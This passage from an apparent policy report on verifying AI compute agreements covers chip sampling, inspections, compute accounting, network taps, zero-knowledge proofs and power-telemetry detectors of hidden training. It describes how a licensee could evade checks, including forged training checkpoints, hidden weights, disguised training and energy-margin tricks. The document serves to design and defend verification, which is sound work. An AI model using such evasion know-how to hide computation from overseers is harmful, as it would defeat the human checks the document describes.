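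Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. That record could omit many chips. Epoch AI, a research organization, counts allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Many of these allegations remain unproven in court, and Epoch AI says the true amount smuggled could be higher or lower. Even an honest seller's record of what its customer holds would omit such chips, so a chip registry would have to account for them.

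Exempt chips create the same problem, even though the verifier has agreed to the exemptions. AI chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit sees no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish training from other jobs. Until there is one, he accepts that some chips will have to run without the logging firmware. He would also like to spare small research and teaching users the burden of monitoring. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the licensee allows the verifier to monitor.

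Suppose 10 percent of the example fleet, or 10,000 chips, is exempt. At full speed, those chips could do most of a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, leaving 2,860 monitored chips to do the rest. Inspectors would then have to sample about 25 of the other 90,000 chips each month, up from 6 with no exemption. If 12,860 chips were exempt, they could do the whole run, and inspectors could not detect it even by sampling every monitored chip.

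Exempting 1.3 percent of the chips is enough to allow a run of 10^25 FLOP, or 0.3 percent if the run can take a year. These are small shares for a cloud company with scientific customers to exempt. An exemption is therefore safe only if something else keeps the exempt chips from training together, such as limits on their connections. Shavit mentions this option but does not say how a verifier would confirm the wiring afterward.

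Reinforcement learning can create a similar gap. In the earlier example, generating attempts took 73 percent of the computation. If the firmware takes snapshots only during weight updates, the chips that generate text record none, and the number of chips inspectors must sample for 10^26 FLOP rises from 6 to about 23. Shavit suggests that snapshots could also cover inference, since a chip producing text holds model weights in its memory.

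### Drawing the sample

The verifier has to choose the chips itself, at random, and announce its choice shortly before the inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a process in which inspectors list a random sample of chip identifiers and the data-center operator then gives them access to those chips. Under the proposal, inspections would preferably come at short notice and at random times to prevent cover-ups. Chips that have passed an inspection must also remain eligible for later samples, or a licensee could move its prohibited run onto chips that inspectors had already cleared.

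Checking every chip in a server is convenient but weakens the sample, because the eight chips often work on the same job. To look for a run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors might open eight servers a month and check all 64 chips, slightly more than the required 62. But they would have made only eight independent draws, so their chance of finding the run over 90 days would be about 27 percent instead of 90. Plant inspectors face the same problem when pests gather in one part of a shipment, and their international standard has a separate method for it.

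Inspectors must also adjust the sample when a fleet mixes chips of different speeds. IAEA sampling plans treat the items in a group as if they all held the same amount of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and an operator diverts what it needs from as few items as possible. A licensee could likewise use its fastest chips for a prohibited training run. If some chips are three times as fast as the rest, inspectors should give them roughly three times the chance of selection.

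The US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that BIS specialists used their own judgment, rather than random sampling, to choose which foreign buyers to visit when goods might reach Russia or Belarus. Most of those interviewed didn't know or use the bureau's main guidelines for choosing. One searched the past 12 months of transactions, another searched five years, and none kept records of the analysis behind their choices. Such targeting may catch more smugglers per visit than random sampling, but if the visits find nothing, inspectors can't calculate how likely the visits were to catch a violation. A verifier could add targeted visits to a random sample, as long as it counts only the random draws in the formula.

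The audit also shows that inspectors could not complete 94 of 676 checks, or 14 percent, in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 544 favorable and 38 unfavorable. The reasons for incomplete checks include uncooperative buyers, restricted sites and goods that inspectors couldn't trace.

If a licensee faces no consequences for failing to produce a requested chip, it can withhold exactly the chips that would incriminate it. If each missing chip counts as a violation, and compliant licensees fail to produce 14 percent of the chips requested, a quarterly sample of 18 chips would wrongly flag 93 percent of compliant licensees. A data center should do better than 14 percent because its chips sit in known racks, but the license still needs to say what happens when a chip is broken, in transit or otherwise unavailable, and how soon the licensee must produce it.

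### Examining a sampled chip

Shavit's inspection has three steps:

- The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one the verifier requested. A match confirms that this is the right chip and that the licensee hasn't secretly resold it.
- The inspector reads the snapshot hashes from the chip's log, to compare them with the training transcripts that the licensee has reported.
- The inspector looks for physical tampering with the parts that do the logging.

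The inspection can take place in the data center or at a neutral site. To use a neutral site, staff pull out the server, remove its storage drives and ship it there, so the licensee doesn't have to let foreign inspectors into the data center.

Serial numbers alone are weak evidence, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case showed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for a first screening, then powering the chip on to verify its identity with a cryptographic key. To check location, they also describe a return request, which gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a specified chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that arrives in time was probably in the country. It could still have spent the previous three months on a prohibited run, so a return request can help detect prohibited training only if the chip also carries a log.

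Inspectors must physically examine chips because the licensee has unlimited access to them and, as Shavit acknowledges, an attacker with such access can defeat a chip's built-in protections. He relies on most hardware attacks causing damage that is very hard to hide, especially if the chip comes in tamper-evident packaging. If inspectors notice the damage only half the time, and their misses are independent from chip to chip, they can compensate by doubling the sample.

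An attack that leaves no visible damage is more serious, because it would work on every chip in the run. If there is a 20 percent chance that the licensee has such a method, the detection probability can't exceed 80 percent, however many chips inspectors examine. Shavit mentions side-channel attacks as one candidate. These infer a chip's secret key from signals such as its power use, and could let a licensee forge the log.

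A backdoor built into the chip at the factory would not show up as damage either. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier take apart a random sample of chips, scan each layer under an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design. This destroys the chips, and modern ones can have up to 100 layers, although the verifier could save time by scanning only the security components. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that simple data-center visits are possible today, but it also cites Brundage and colleagues, who describe the highest level of assurance for AI audits, which includes short-notice visits and destructive testing, as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

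### Later work and costs

No one appears to have revised Shavit's formula since 2023. Later proposals have mostly adopted the idea of sampling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes chips with unique identifiers and activity logs that inspectors can analyze. Baker and colleagues would sample chips to check who holds them and where, from manufacture to destruction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a frontier run needs so many chips. The example fleet supports this argument for a run of 10^26 FLOP on listed chips, but gives it much less support for a small share of a run.

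The published cost estimates concern smuggling. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calculates the number of checks as ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S), where p is the desired chance of detection, N is the number of smuggled chips to detect, and S is the worldwide stock of controlled chips. This is Shavit's formula for a single round of inspections, without the snapshot term. If 10,000 of a million chips are smuggled, inspectors need 229 checks for a 90 percent chance of detection, or about 460 checks a year to have that chance in every six-month period.

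CNAS estimates a cost of $200 per check plus about $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mostly for staff at 30 offices around the world. At 500 checks a year, the total is about $10.9 million, and ten times as many checks would add less than $1 million.

At CNAS's rate of one chip in 2,000 per year, inspectors would check only 50 of the 100,000 chips in the example licensee's fleet each year, or 25 in six months. If 1,000 chips had gone missing, those 25 checks would have a 22 percent chance of revealing it.

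Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, propose that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. They estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 per inspection, far above CNAS's $200. They seem to count a visit to a whole site as one inspection, in which an auditor checks the number of servers and picks a few to examine more closely.

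Checking a chip for training would take longer than the ten minutes or less of staff time that CNAS allows per chip. Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector per year works out to about two hours each. At CNAS's staff cost of $300,000 a year, plus $100 to ship the chip and a replacement, each inspection would cost about $400. Looking for runs of 10^25 FLOP in the example fleet would take about 750 inspections a year and cost $300,000. Looking for runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 7,600 and cost $3 million. The fleet's chips are worth $4 billion at CNAS's assumed price of $40,000 each. The inspection estimates leave out the logging firmware and the work of checking transcripts, which may well cost more than the inspections.

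The disruption to the licensee could matter more than the money. Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add little to the swaps that data centers already make, citing a study in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips per year. At that rate, the example fleet would replace 450 chips a year. The licensee could easily handle pulling another 70 or so to look for runs of 10^26 FLOP. Looking for runs of 10^24 FLOP would require pulling 17 times as many chips as the licensee normally replaces, and inspectors would probably have to work on site.

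## Showing that no computing time is missing from the records

Any snapshot hash an inspector reads on a sampled chip has to match a job in the licensee's records. A licensee that wants to hide a prohibited run can describe it as something else or leave it out. The verifier can expose a false description by rerunning the job. It can't rerun a job that was left out, so it has to add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done.

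### Rerunning parts of a declared job

A training transcript consists of the training data in the order the software used it, the code, the settings (including any random seeds) and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier checks a stretch of the run by retraining from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the resulting weights with the licensee's. With 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, rerunning ten stretches takes about 1 percent of the original computation. Jia and colleagues published this method in 2021 as "proof-of-learning".

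An honest licensee's weights may still differ slightly from the verifier's. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one run to the next, and the resulting differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

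Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model of 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The slowdown is much larger when chips split single steps of the calculation, as they do for very large models. The existing fixed-order settings then reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent.

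The verifier could instead accept small differences between its recomputed checkpoints and the recorded ones, but a cheater can exploit that tolerance. Soon after the first proof-of-learning scheme appeared, other researchers published attacks that produce checkpoints that pass verification without all the training between them. Such a forgery helps a licensee hide a prohibited run only if it takes less computation than honest training. If faking the transcript of a permitted run takes a tenth of the computation, the licensee can spend the other nine tenths on a prohibited run and still have a record for every hour.

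Baker and colleagues describe an attack that even an exact rerun would not reveal. The licensee hides finished weights in the training data, and its code loads them at the right moment. The verifier runs the same code, so it gets the same result. As a defense, they suggest requiring the code to follow the standard structure of training, in which each step may change the weights only through a simple function of the calculated adjustments. The verifier could then calculate the adjustments with its own code. They would also require random starting weights and a random data order, which the verifier can check. They acknowledge that these defenses rely on rules of thumb and that new attacks could get past them.

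Requiring each run to start from random weights also helps enforce a FLOP limit. Otherwise, a licensee could declare one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before.

By late 2026, researchers had made more progress on rerunning inference than on rerunning training. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what a verifier must know to repeat inference exactly: the chip model, the weights, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips handled together). Only the batch size changes while the system runs, and logging it takes a single number. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic in software for a 4-billion-weight model, but the program is a proof of concept and not yet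 efficient. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated reruns on a frontier-scale training run whose operator was trying to cheat.

If reruns are reliable, the verifier doesn't need many of them. A run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days takes up 3.2 percent of the example fleet's chip time at 40 percent utilization. If the licensee hides that time behind false records, checking 92 random records gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the same chance requires about 930 checks. The verifier must choose records in proportion to the chip time they cover. Otherwise, the licensee could hide the false work in a few huge records among millions of small ones.

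### Adding up the chip time

Compute accounting tests whether the records cover everything. Baker and colleagues describe several versions, and the simplest has four steps:

1. Count the possible work. For the example fleet, that is 216 million chip-hours in 90 days.
2. Measure how many of those hours the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server.
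3. Convert the verified records into chip-hours. The verifier works out the FLOP in each job from the size of the model and the amount of data, then divides by the FLOP a chip does in an hour at the assumed utilization.
4. Subtract. Whatever remains is unaccounted compute.

Suppose the meters show that every chip was active throughout, and the verified records contain 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, a chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the records account for 194 million chip-hours, or 90 percent of the fleet's total. The fleet could have done another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the remaining 22 million chip-hours.

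| Share of chip time unexplained | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization | FLOP in 90 days at full speed | FLOP in a year at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, 5 percent of computing time missing from the records is too much for one quarter. Even 1 percent is too much if it recurs all year.

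Some of the necessary records already exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor uses a cloud provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics to total the FLOP it supplied to each customer. Bills are useful because the customer has its own copy. But bills only show who had the chips, and a customer's account of how it used them is no more reliable than the licensee's. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness.

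### Where the accounts go wrong

The biggest source of error is utilization. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the verifier assumes 40 percent, but the licensee's engineers have reached 44 percent without disclosing it. The declared jobs then take 9 percent less time than the verifier calculates. Over 90 days, the example fleet could use the time saved to do about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work, and its records would still seem to account for every hour. To keep the possible hidden work below 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to know the utilization to within about 1.3 percentage points.

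Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high utilization, so that a cheater gains nothing from extra efficiency. But if the verifier assumes 44 percent and a compliant licensee reaches only 40, the licensee can explain just 91 percent of its time. The verifier could help it run its chips more efficiently, though a government that restricts chip exports may not want to share that expertise. Throughput also fluctuates in well-run operations. Meta's varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 model, which is more than the 0.8 percent gap permissible under a limit of 10^25 FLOP over a year.

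Other gaps have more ordinary causes:

- **Idle time.** A meter can confirm that a chip was idle, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. Without a meter, "idle" is an easy label for hours the licensee doesn't want to explain.
- **Repairs.** A chip that leaves its rack also leaves its meter. If 1 percent of the fleet is always away for repair and the verifier can't follow it, that alone uses up the 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the table's first row. The licensee could keep such chips under seal until they return to a monitored rack.
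- **Non-AI jobs.** Power monitoring alone can't distinguish climate models or financial simulations from training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such jobs to ordinary processors, developing a rerun method for each kind, or letting the verifier read the code where it isn't sensitive.
- **Padded declarations.** A licensee can claim more work than it did. It can submit the same job twice, add calculations to the code that it never actually ran, or declare inference whose answers it can predict more cheaply than by running the model.

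The verifier can search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results that only the full model would produce. Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations in the code harder to detect than duplicates or a failure to run the full model. An honest operator's code may also contain some waste, like the repeated calculations that could inflate an operator's hardware count by half in Scher and Thiergart's example.

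### How much a power meter leaves open

A meter on the power cable only partly solves the utilization problem. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could go undetected even with a perfectly accurate meter. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the values.

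A cheater can run its declared job on values that need little energy. If the verifier assumes ordinary values, the cheater can use the leftover energy for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues built such a schedule, which drew the same energy as an honest run while hiding work equal to 41 percent of what the chip could do at top speed in the declared format. Their worst-case bound is higher than 100 percent, at 116, because the hidden work can use a faster 8-bit format.

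The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the bound to 34 percent if the verifier also knows the clock speed, which no method ready for deployment can show. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 100 percent. Assuming that hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the real language-model calculations tested lowers it to 7.1 percent. Ruling out the energy use of a cold, unused chip brings it to 5.9 percent.

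Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and offer no bound for a whole facility. If 5.9 percent did apply across the example fleet, about 4.6 × 10^25 operations could be hidden in 90 days. That limit would rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations in one quarter, though not over a year, and it would be far too loose to rule out a run of 10^25. These are worst cases, and a real cheater might not manage to combine every advantage.

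Other measurements could narrow the range. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether each hour's power pattern fits the declared job. For comparison, the verifier needs trustworthy recordings of permitted work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found that leaving idle time out of these recordings caused almost constant alarms, which anyone would notice. But when the operator secretly trained during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on permitted work.

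*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timed puzzles that reveal how busy a chip is, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that such tests run on the operator's own hardware, which the verifier can't trust. Parshall suggests comparing grid data with readings from meters inside a declared site to check that no power goes to a hidden part of it, but leaves this for future work.

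### Records that nobody can rewrite

Accounting is only as good as the records that go into it, and a licensee that expects an audit in June can spend May rewriting its logs. Cankaya's design, published in 2026, prevents this with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. It works as follows:

1. The licensee groups its chips into pods, which for inference can be as small as a few hundred chips. Every cable between a pod and the outside passes through a tap.
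2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash and sends only the hashes to the verifier. These are the verifier's cryptographic commitments: they fix the content of the traffic without revealing it.
3. The licensee keeps the traffic itself, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and lists which job each stretch belongs to.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The licensee must bring the matching data into a guarded room in the data center that has no outside connection.
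5. At least three computer systems in the room, one trusted by the licensee, one by the verifier and one by a third party, rebuild the files and rerun the declared computation. A short result leaves the room only if they agree.

Suppose a pod sends out the weights of a prohibited model on March 3. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the hash to the verifier within moments. If the licensee tries in May to pass off that traffic as answers to customers, it will need a set of answers with exactly the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. It can't remove the hash either, because the verifier already has a copy. To stop the licensee from intercepting hashes on their way to the verifier, Cankaya suggests that the taps also sign a running summary of everything they have sent, so that if one hash went missing, the rest would no longer match the summary.

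With an ordinary log, an auditor can't tell a deleted entry from an hour with no activity. Here, the hash proves that there was traffic, so a licensee that can't produce the matching data fails the challenge, whatever the data contained. The verifier also notices if hashes stop arriving from a tap. The licensee can hardly cite storage costs as an excuse, because Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data costs on the order of 0.01 percent as much as processing it with a large model.

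Cankaya's design aims to avoid any digital component that both sides must trust. For example, the licensee receives a copy of everything the taps send and recomputes the hashes to check that they contain no stolen data. The optical splitters that make these copies contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them. Cankaya asks readers to find flaws in the design.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an earlier research note by Cankaya, estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. Taps on the much faster links inside it would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably have to sample the traffic. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange so much data. The verifier must either treat a whole training cluster as one pod or tap the fast internal links.

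Taps at the edge of a pod don't directly show what the chips inside are doing. The design relies on a hidden run being of little use until its results leave the pod. Cankaya believes that shielding and jamming could keep secret channels below kilobits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a model with 400 billion two-byte weights would take about 200 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words a second, so someone could still consult a hidden model inside the pod. A person could also carry the weights out on a drive, which is why Cankaya wants constant monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves and the devices they touch.

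*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies similar reasoning to the permitted traffic. The verifier checks how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, because a better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message.

A license that bans the training run itself, even if no one uses the model, still requires accounting for chip time inside the pods. Cankaya includes such accounting as a supporting mechanism but leaves the details to work others have yet to publish.

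### What zero-knowledge proofs can add

The guarded room is needed because someone has to examine the licensee's data. A zero-knowledge proof would make this examination unnecessary. The licensee could use it to convince a verifier that a calculation on secret data, such as model weights, had a certain result. The verifier would check a short mathematical proof that reveals nothing else about the data.

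Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model of 13 billion weights. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves one step of a light form of fine-tuning on models of up to 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. At that rate, proving a million steps would take one chip about eight years, and frontier runs use far larger models and batches. Earlier proofs of full training covered models with tens of millions of weights. These systems also prove a version of the calculation with simplified arithmetic, which differs slightly from what the chips did.

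For inference, proving only a random sample of requests makes the computation more manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day at zkLLM's speed. If all of them succeed, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's declared requests were false. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips.

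Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a similar shortcut for training. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run. When the verifier challenges a step, the developer reruns it on ordinary chips, and the proof covers only a random selection of the numbers. They estimate this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026.

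The paper lists 13 open problems and describes proving the weight-adjustment calculation at a meaningful scale as the riskiest. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only part of their weights for each token. A licensee could therefore do much of today's frontier training in ways the proofs can't handle.

Each proof in this design would carry a running count of the FLOP used so far, and the developer could prove that the count never passed 10^25. This would be strong evidence about that run but would not rule out another, because the proof covers only the data and weights the developer committed to. A licensee could start a second run without committing to its data or weights, and would not have to falsify any part of the first proof.

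To use such proofs as evidence of absence, the verifier has to compare the compute they cover with what the fleet could have done. Suppose the licensee supplies flawless proofs for 40 permitted runs that total 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the example fleet could have done 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days. That leaves 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained, enough for one more run above the higher limit. The proofs still make the figure for declared work more reliable, and the verifier no longer has to worry about padding in those runs.

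*Notes on software based compute usage verification* considers the harder question of whether owners could use cryptography to prove that their chips did little besides one permitted computation. It also suggests the simpler alternative of putting the chips in a data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each chip together.

### When something does not match

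Compliant licensees will have failed checks and unexplained hours too. As Cankaya notes, a verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it was caused by a cheating attempt, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The arrangement will fail because of false alarms if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but a cheater can disguise its violations as faults if the verifier excuses them all.

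Random hardware errors should account for only a few mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to 1 or 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, depending on the study. At those rates, the example fleet would have at most about six errors in 90 days, and a sample of 1,000 records would almost certainly contain none. But the studies date from 2011 and 2015, and AI chips under heavy load may have higher error rates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how to distinguish silent data errors from deliberate changes as an open question. Software faults and bad record-keeping are probably more common than either.

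The verifier can allow for such faults by acting only when the number of mismatches reaches a threshold. Suppose one in 1,000 honest records fails for innocent reasons. A compliant licensee then has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a sample of 1,000. If a licensee has hidden a run of 10^25 FLOP behind false records, about 33 checks will fail, so a threshold of ten separates violators from compliant licensees almost perfectly. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, only about four checks would fail on average. A threshold of four would then flag about 2 percent of compliant licensees each quarter and miss about 40 percent of violators, so the verifier would need a larger sample or records with fewer innocent failures.

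Cosmic rays cause failures at random, but a hidden run occupies particular chips for weeks, so its failures would cluster. After a failure, the verifier can therefore draw a second sample from the same pods and dates to check for others. Baker and colleagues compare this kind of closer investigation to the IAEA's practice of retaking a nuclear facility's inventory from scratch. It is slow and costly, which gives the operator a reason to keep good records. If the second sample doesn't settle the matter, the verifier can request more than a yes-or-no answer from the guarded room, or ask to see the code.

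Unexplained chip time needs its own rule, because there may be no particular record to investigate. The cautious rule is to assume that the licensee used all of it for one prohibited run, and to keep a running total from quarter to quarter. A licensee with 1 percent of its chip time unexplained would then reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after four quarters. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier could no longer certify compliance, even though it had no evidence of a violation. The license should state in advance whether this would lead to a deadline for better records, closer monitoring of some pods, or a pause in further shipments.

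## Experiments on detecting training from chip readings and power draw

When a licensee's records leave chip time unexplained, a verifier can look for evidence elsewhere. A chip's power draw, temperature and memory use depend on what it is computing. Total energy is only a loose guide to the amount of computation, as the bounds from Kimpson and colleagues showed, but second-to-second changes in these readings can reveal the kind of work. Three research teams published tests of this idea in 2026, using the chips' own readings, a probe on a power cable, and a simulated meter for a whole facility.

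### What training does to a chip's power draw

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In a large run, each step has four parts:

- **Forward pass.** This is the prediction step, the only part that inference needs.
- **Backward pass.** The software works out how to adjust the weights, at about twice the cost of the forward pass.
- **Communication.** The chips exchange and combine their proposed changes.
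- **Optimizer update.** The chips apply the combined change to the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that training uses three times as much energy per token as inference, and that no disguise can remove this difference without stopping the training. This is of limited help to a verifier, because a power sensor doesn't count tokens, and a chip can draw the same power in both cases while processing fewer tokens when it trains. In practice, detectors rely heavily on timing.

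On a single chip, power draw dips briefly during the optimizer update because the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the clearest sign of training in their recordings.

Across thousands of chips, the pauses for communication produce a much larger signal. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing the power draw of data centers, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent when it stops computing to communicate. The power draw of a training job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Swings from unrelated jobs on that many chips would largely average out. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that in a synchronized run, the chips' power draw rises and falls together because each chip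 waits for the others before continuing.

This rhythm can be visible well outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the US utility Dominion that showed an oscillation about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 Hz). The oscillation came from AI load, though it first looked like a fault in the grid's stability.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because generating attempts looks like inference. In the earlier example, a detector could recognize at most 27 percent of the computation as training. For a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP on the example fleet, that share equals the work of about 870 chips instead of 3,215. None of the three teams tested reinforcement learning.

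### Readings built into the chip

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200 data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Collecting the readings doesn't expose weights or training data, or noticeably slow the chip.

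Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, trends and signs of repetition. They then trained a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer. On runs excluded from its training data, it labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the windows that contained training and mislabeled 3.06 percent of the others as training.

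A simpler rule, such as one based on how many calculations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory, would have done much worse. That number tends to be high in training, but 101 of the 286 kinds of non-training work that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100 also fell within the range typical of training.

The classifier was also at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work when it was trained on eight chip models and tested on the ninth, whichever model was left out. A verifier might therefore not need to build a new detector for every chip model it licenses.

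Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari built 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier after each round. To estimate how it would handle a new disguise, they left one family at a time out of its training data and tested it on that family. On average, it recognized 95.2 percent of the training in these tests, or 92.2 percent when the tests included two families of disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. It recognized 87 percent of the training in one of those two families and 43 percent in the other.

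Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it recognized that disguise every time. A verifier would therefore benefit from keeping its detector secret and updating it often. The classifier also did better on groups of chips than on single chips, catching at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. But Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight chips at once, all in one server. They expect training across many servers to be distinctive too, because the chips exchange so much data, but they have not tested this.

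### A probe on one chip's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip, using a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. Each recording lasted five seconds, at ten million readings a second. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and another 680 of training under four kinds of disguise.

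Their detector first classifies work as AI or non-AI, then classifies the AI work as training or inference. In tests on language models it had not seen, it put 97 percent of recordings in the correct class of the three. Labeling everything as training would have been right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy was still 95 percent when the detector used only about one in every 256 readings, so a deployed probe could sample more slowly and probably be cheaper.

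When Gargiulo and Kulp held back one disguise at a time, the detector caught at least 99 percent of training under three of them and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth, depending on which of the 17 models was involved. They then added a rule that checks any recording the detector has labeled as inference for the optimizer update's dip, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms in their own recordings, but it caused some in recordings that weren't used to set it.

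The inference recordings limit the result because they all cover prompt processing. None covers a model generating its answer token by token, which loads a chip quite differently. Kimpson later tried two published versions of the detector on another H200 with a much smaller model. The version trained to resist disguises labeled every window of prompt processing as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The measuring equipment also differed, so these results don't overturn the 97 percent figure. They do show that a detector can fail badly on permitted work that differs from the examples it was trained on.

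Kimpson's own detector learns the patterns of the work that the licensee has declared and flags anything else, so it doesn't have to learn what training looks like. In tests based on 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. However, the results depended on which recordings it learned from. A version that learned from four minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, and harmless non-AI jobs set off the detector almost continuously.

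### A meter for a whole facility

A large site is more likely to have meters on its main power lines than on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would record and built a detector for the rhythm of training.

The rhythm drifts in a real run because one overheated chip or congested link can delay all the other chips. A test for a fixed rhythm caught 98 percent of simulated runs without drift but 59 percent of those with slight drift. The new detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second stretches. It measures the strength of every rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, then searches for a strong one that shifts only gradually from one stretch to the next. Inference makes power fluctuate too, but in the simulation it produces no lasting rhythm.

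Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of recordings without a large training run would trigger it. At that setting, the detector caught at least 96 percent of runs that weren't hidden, at every level of drift they tried. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, and an ordinary billing meter would be far too slow.

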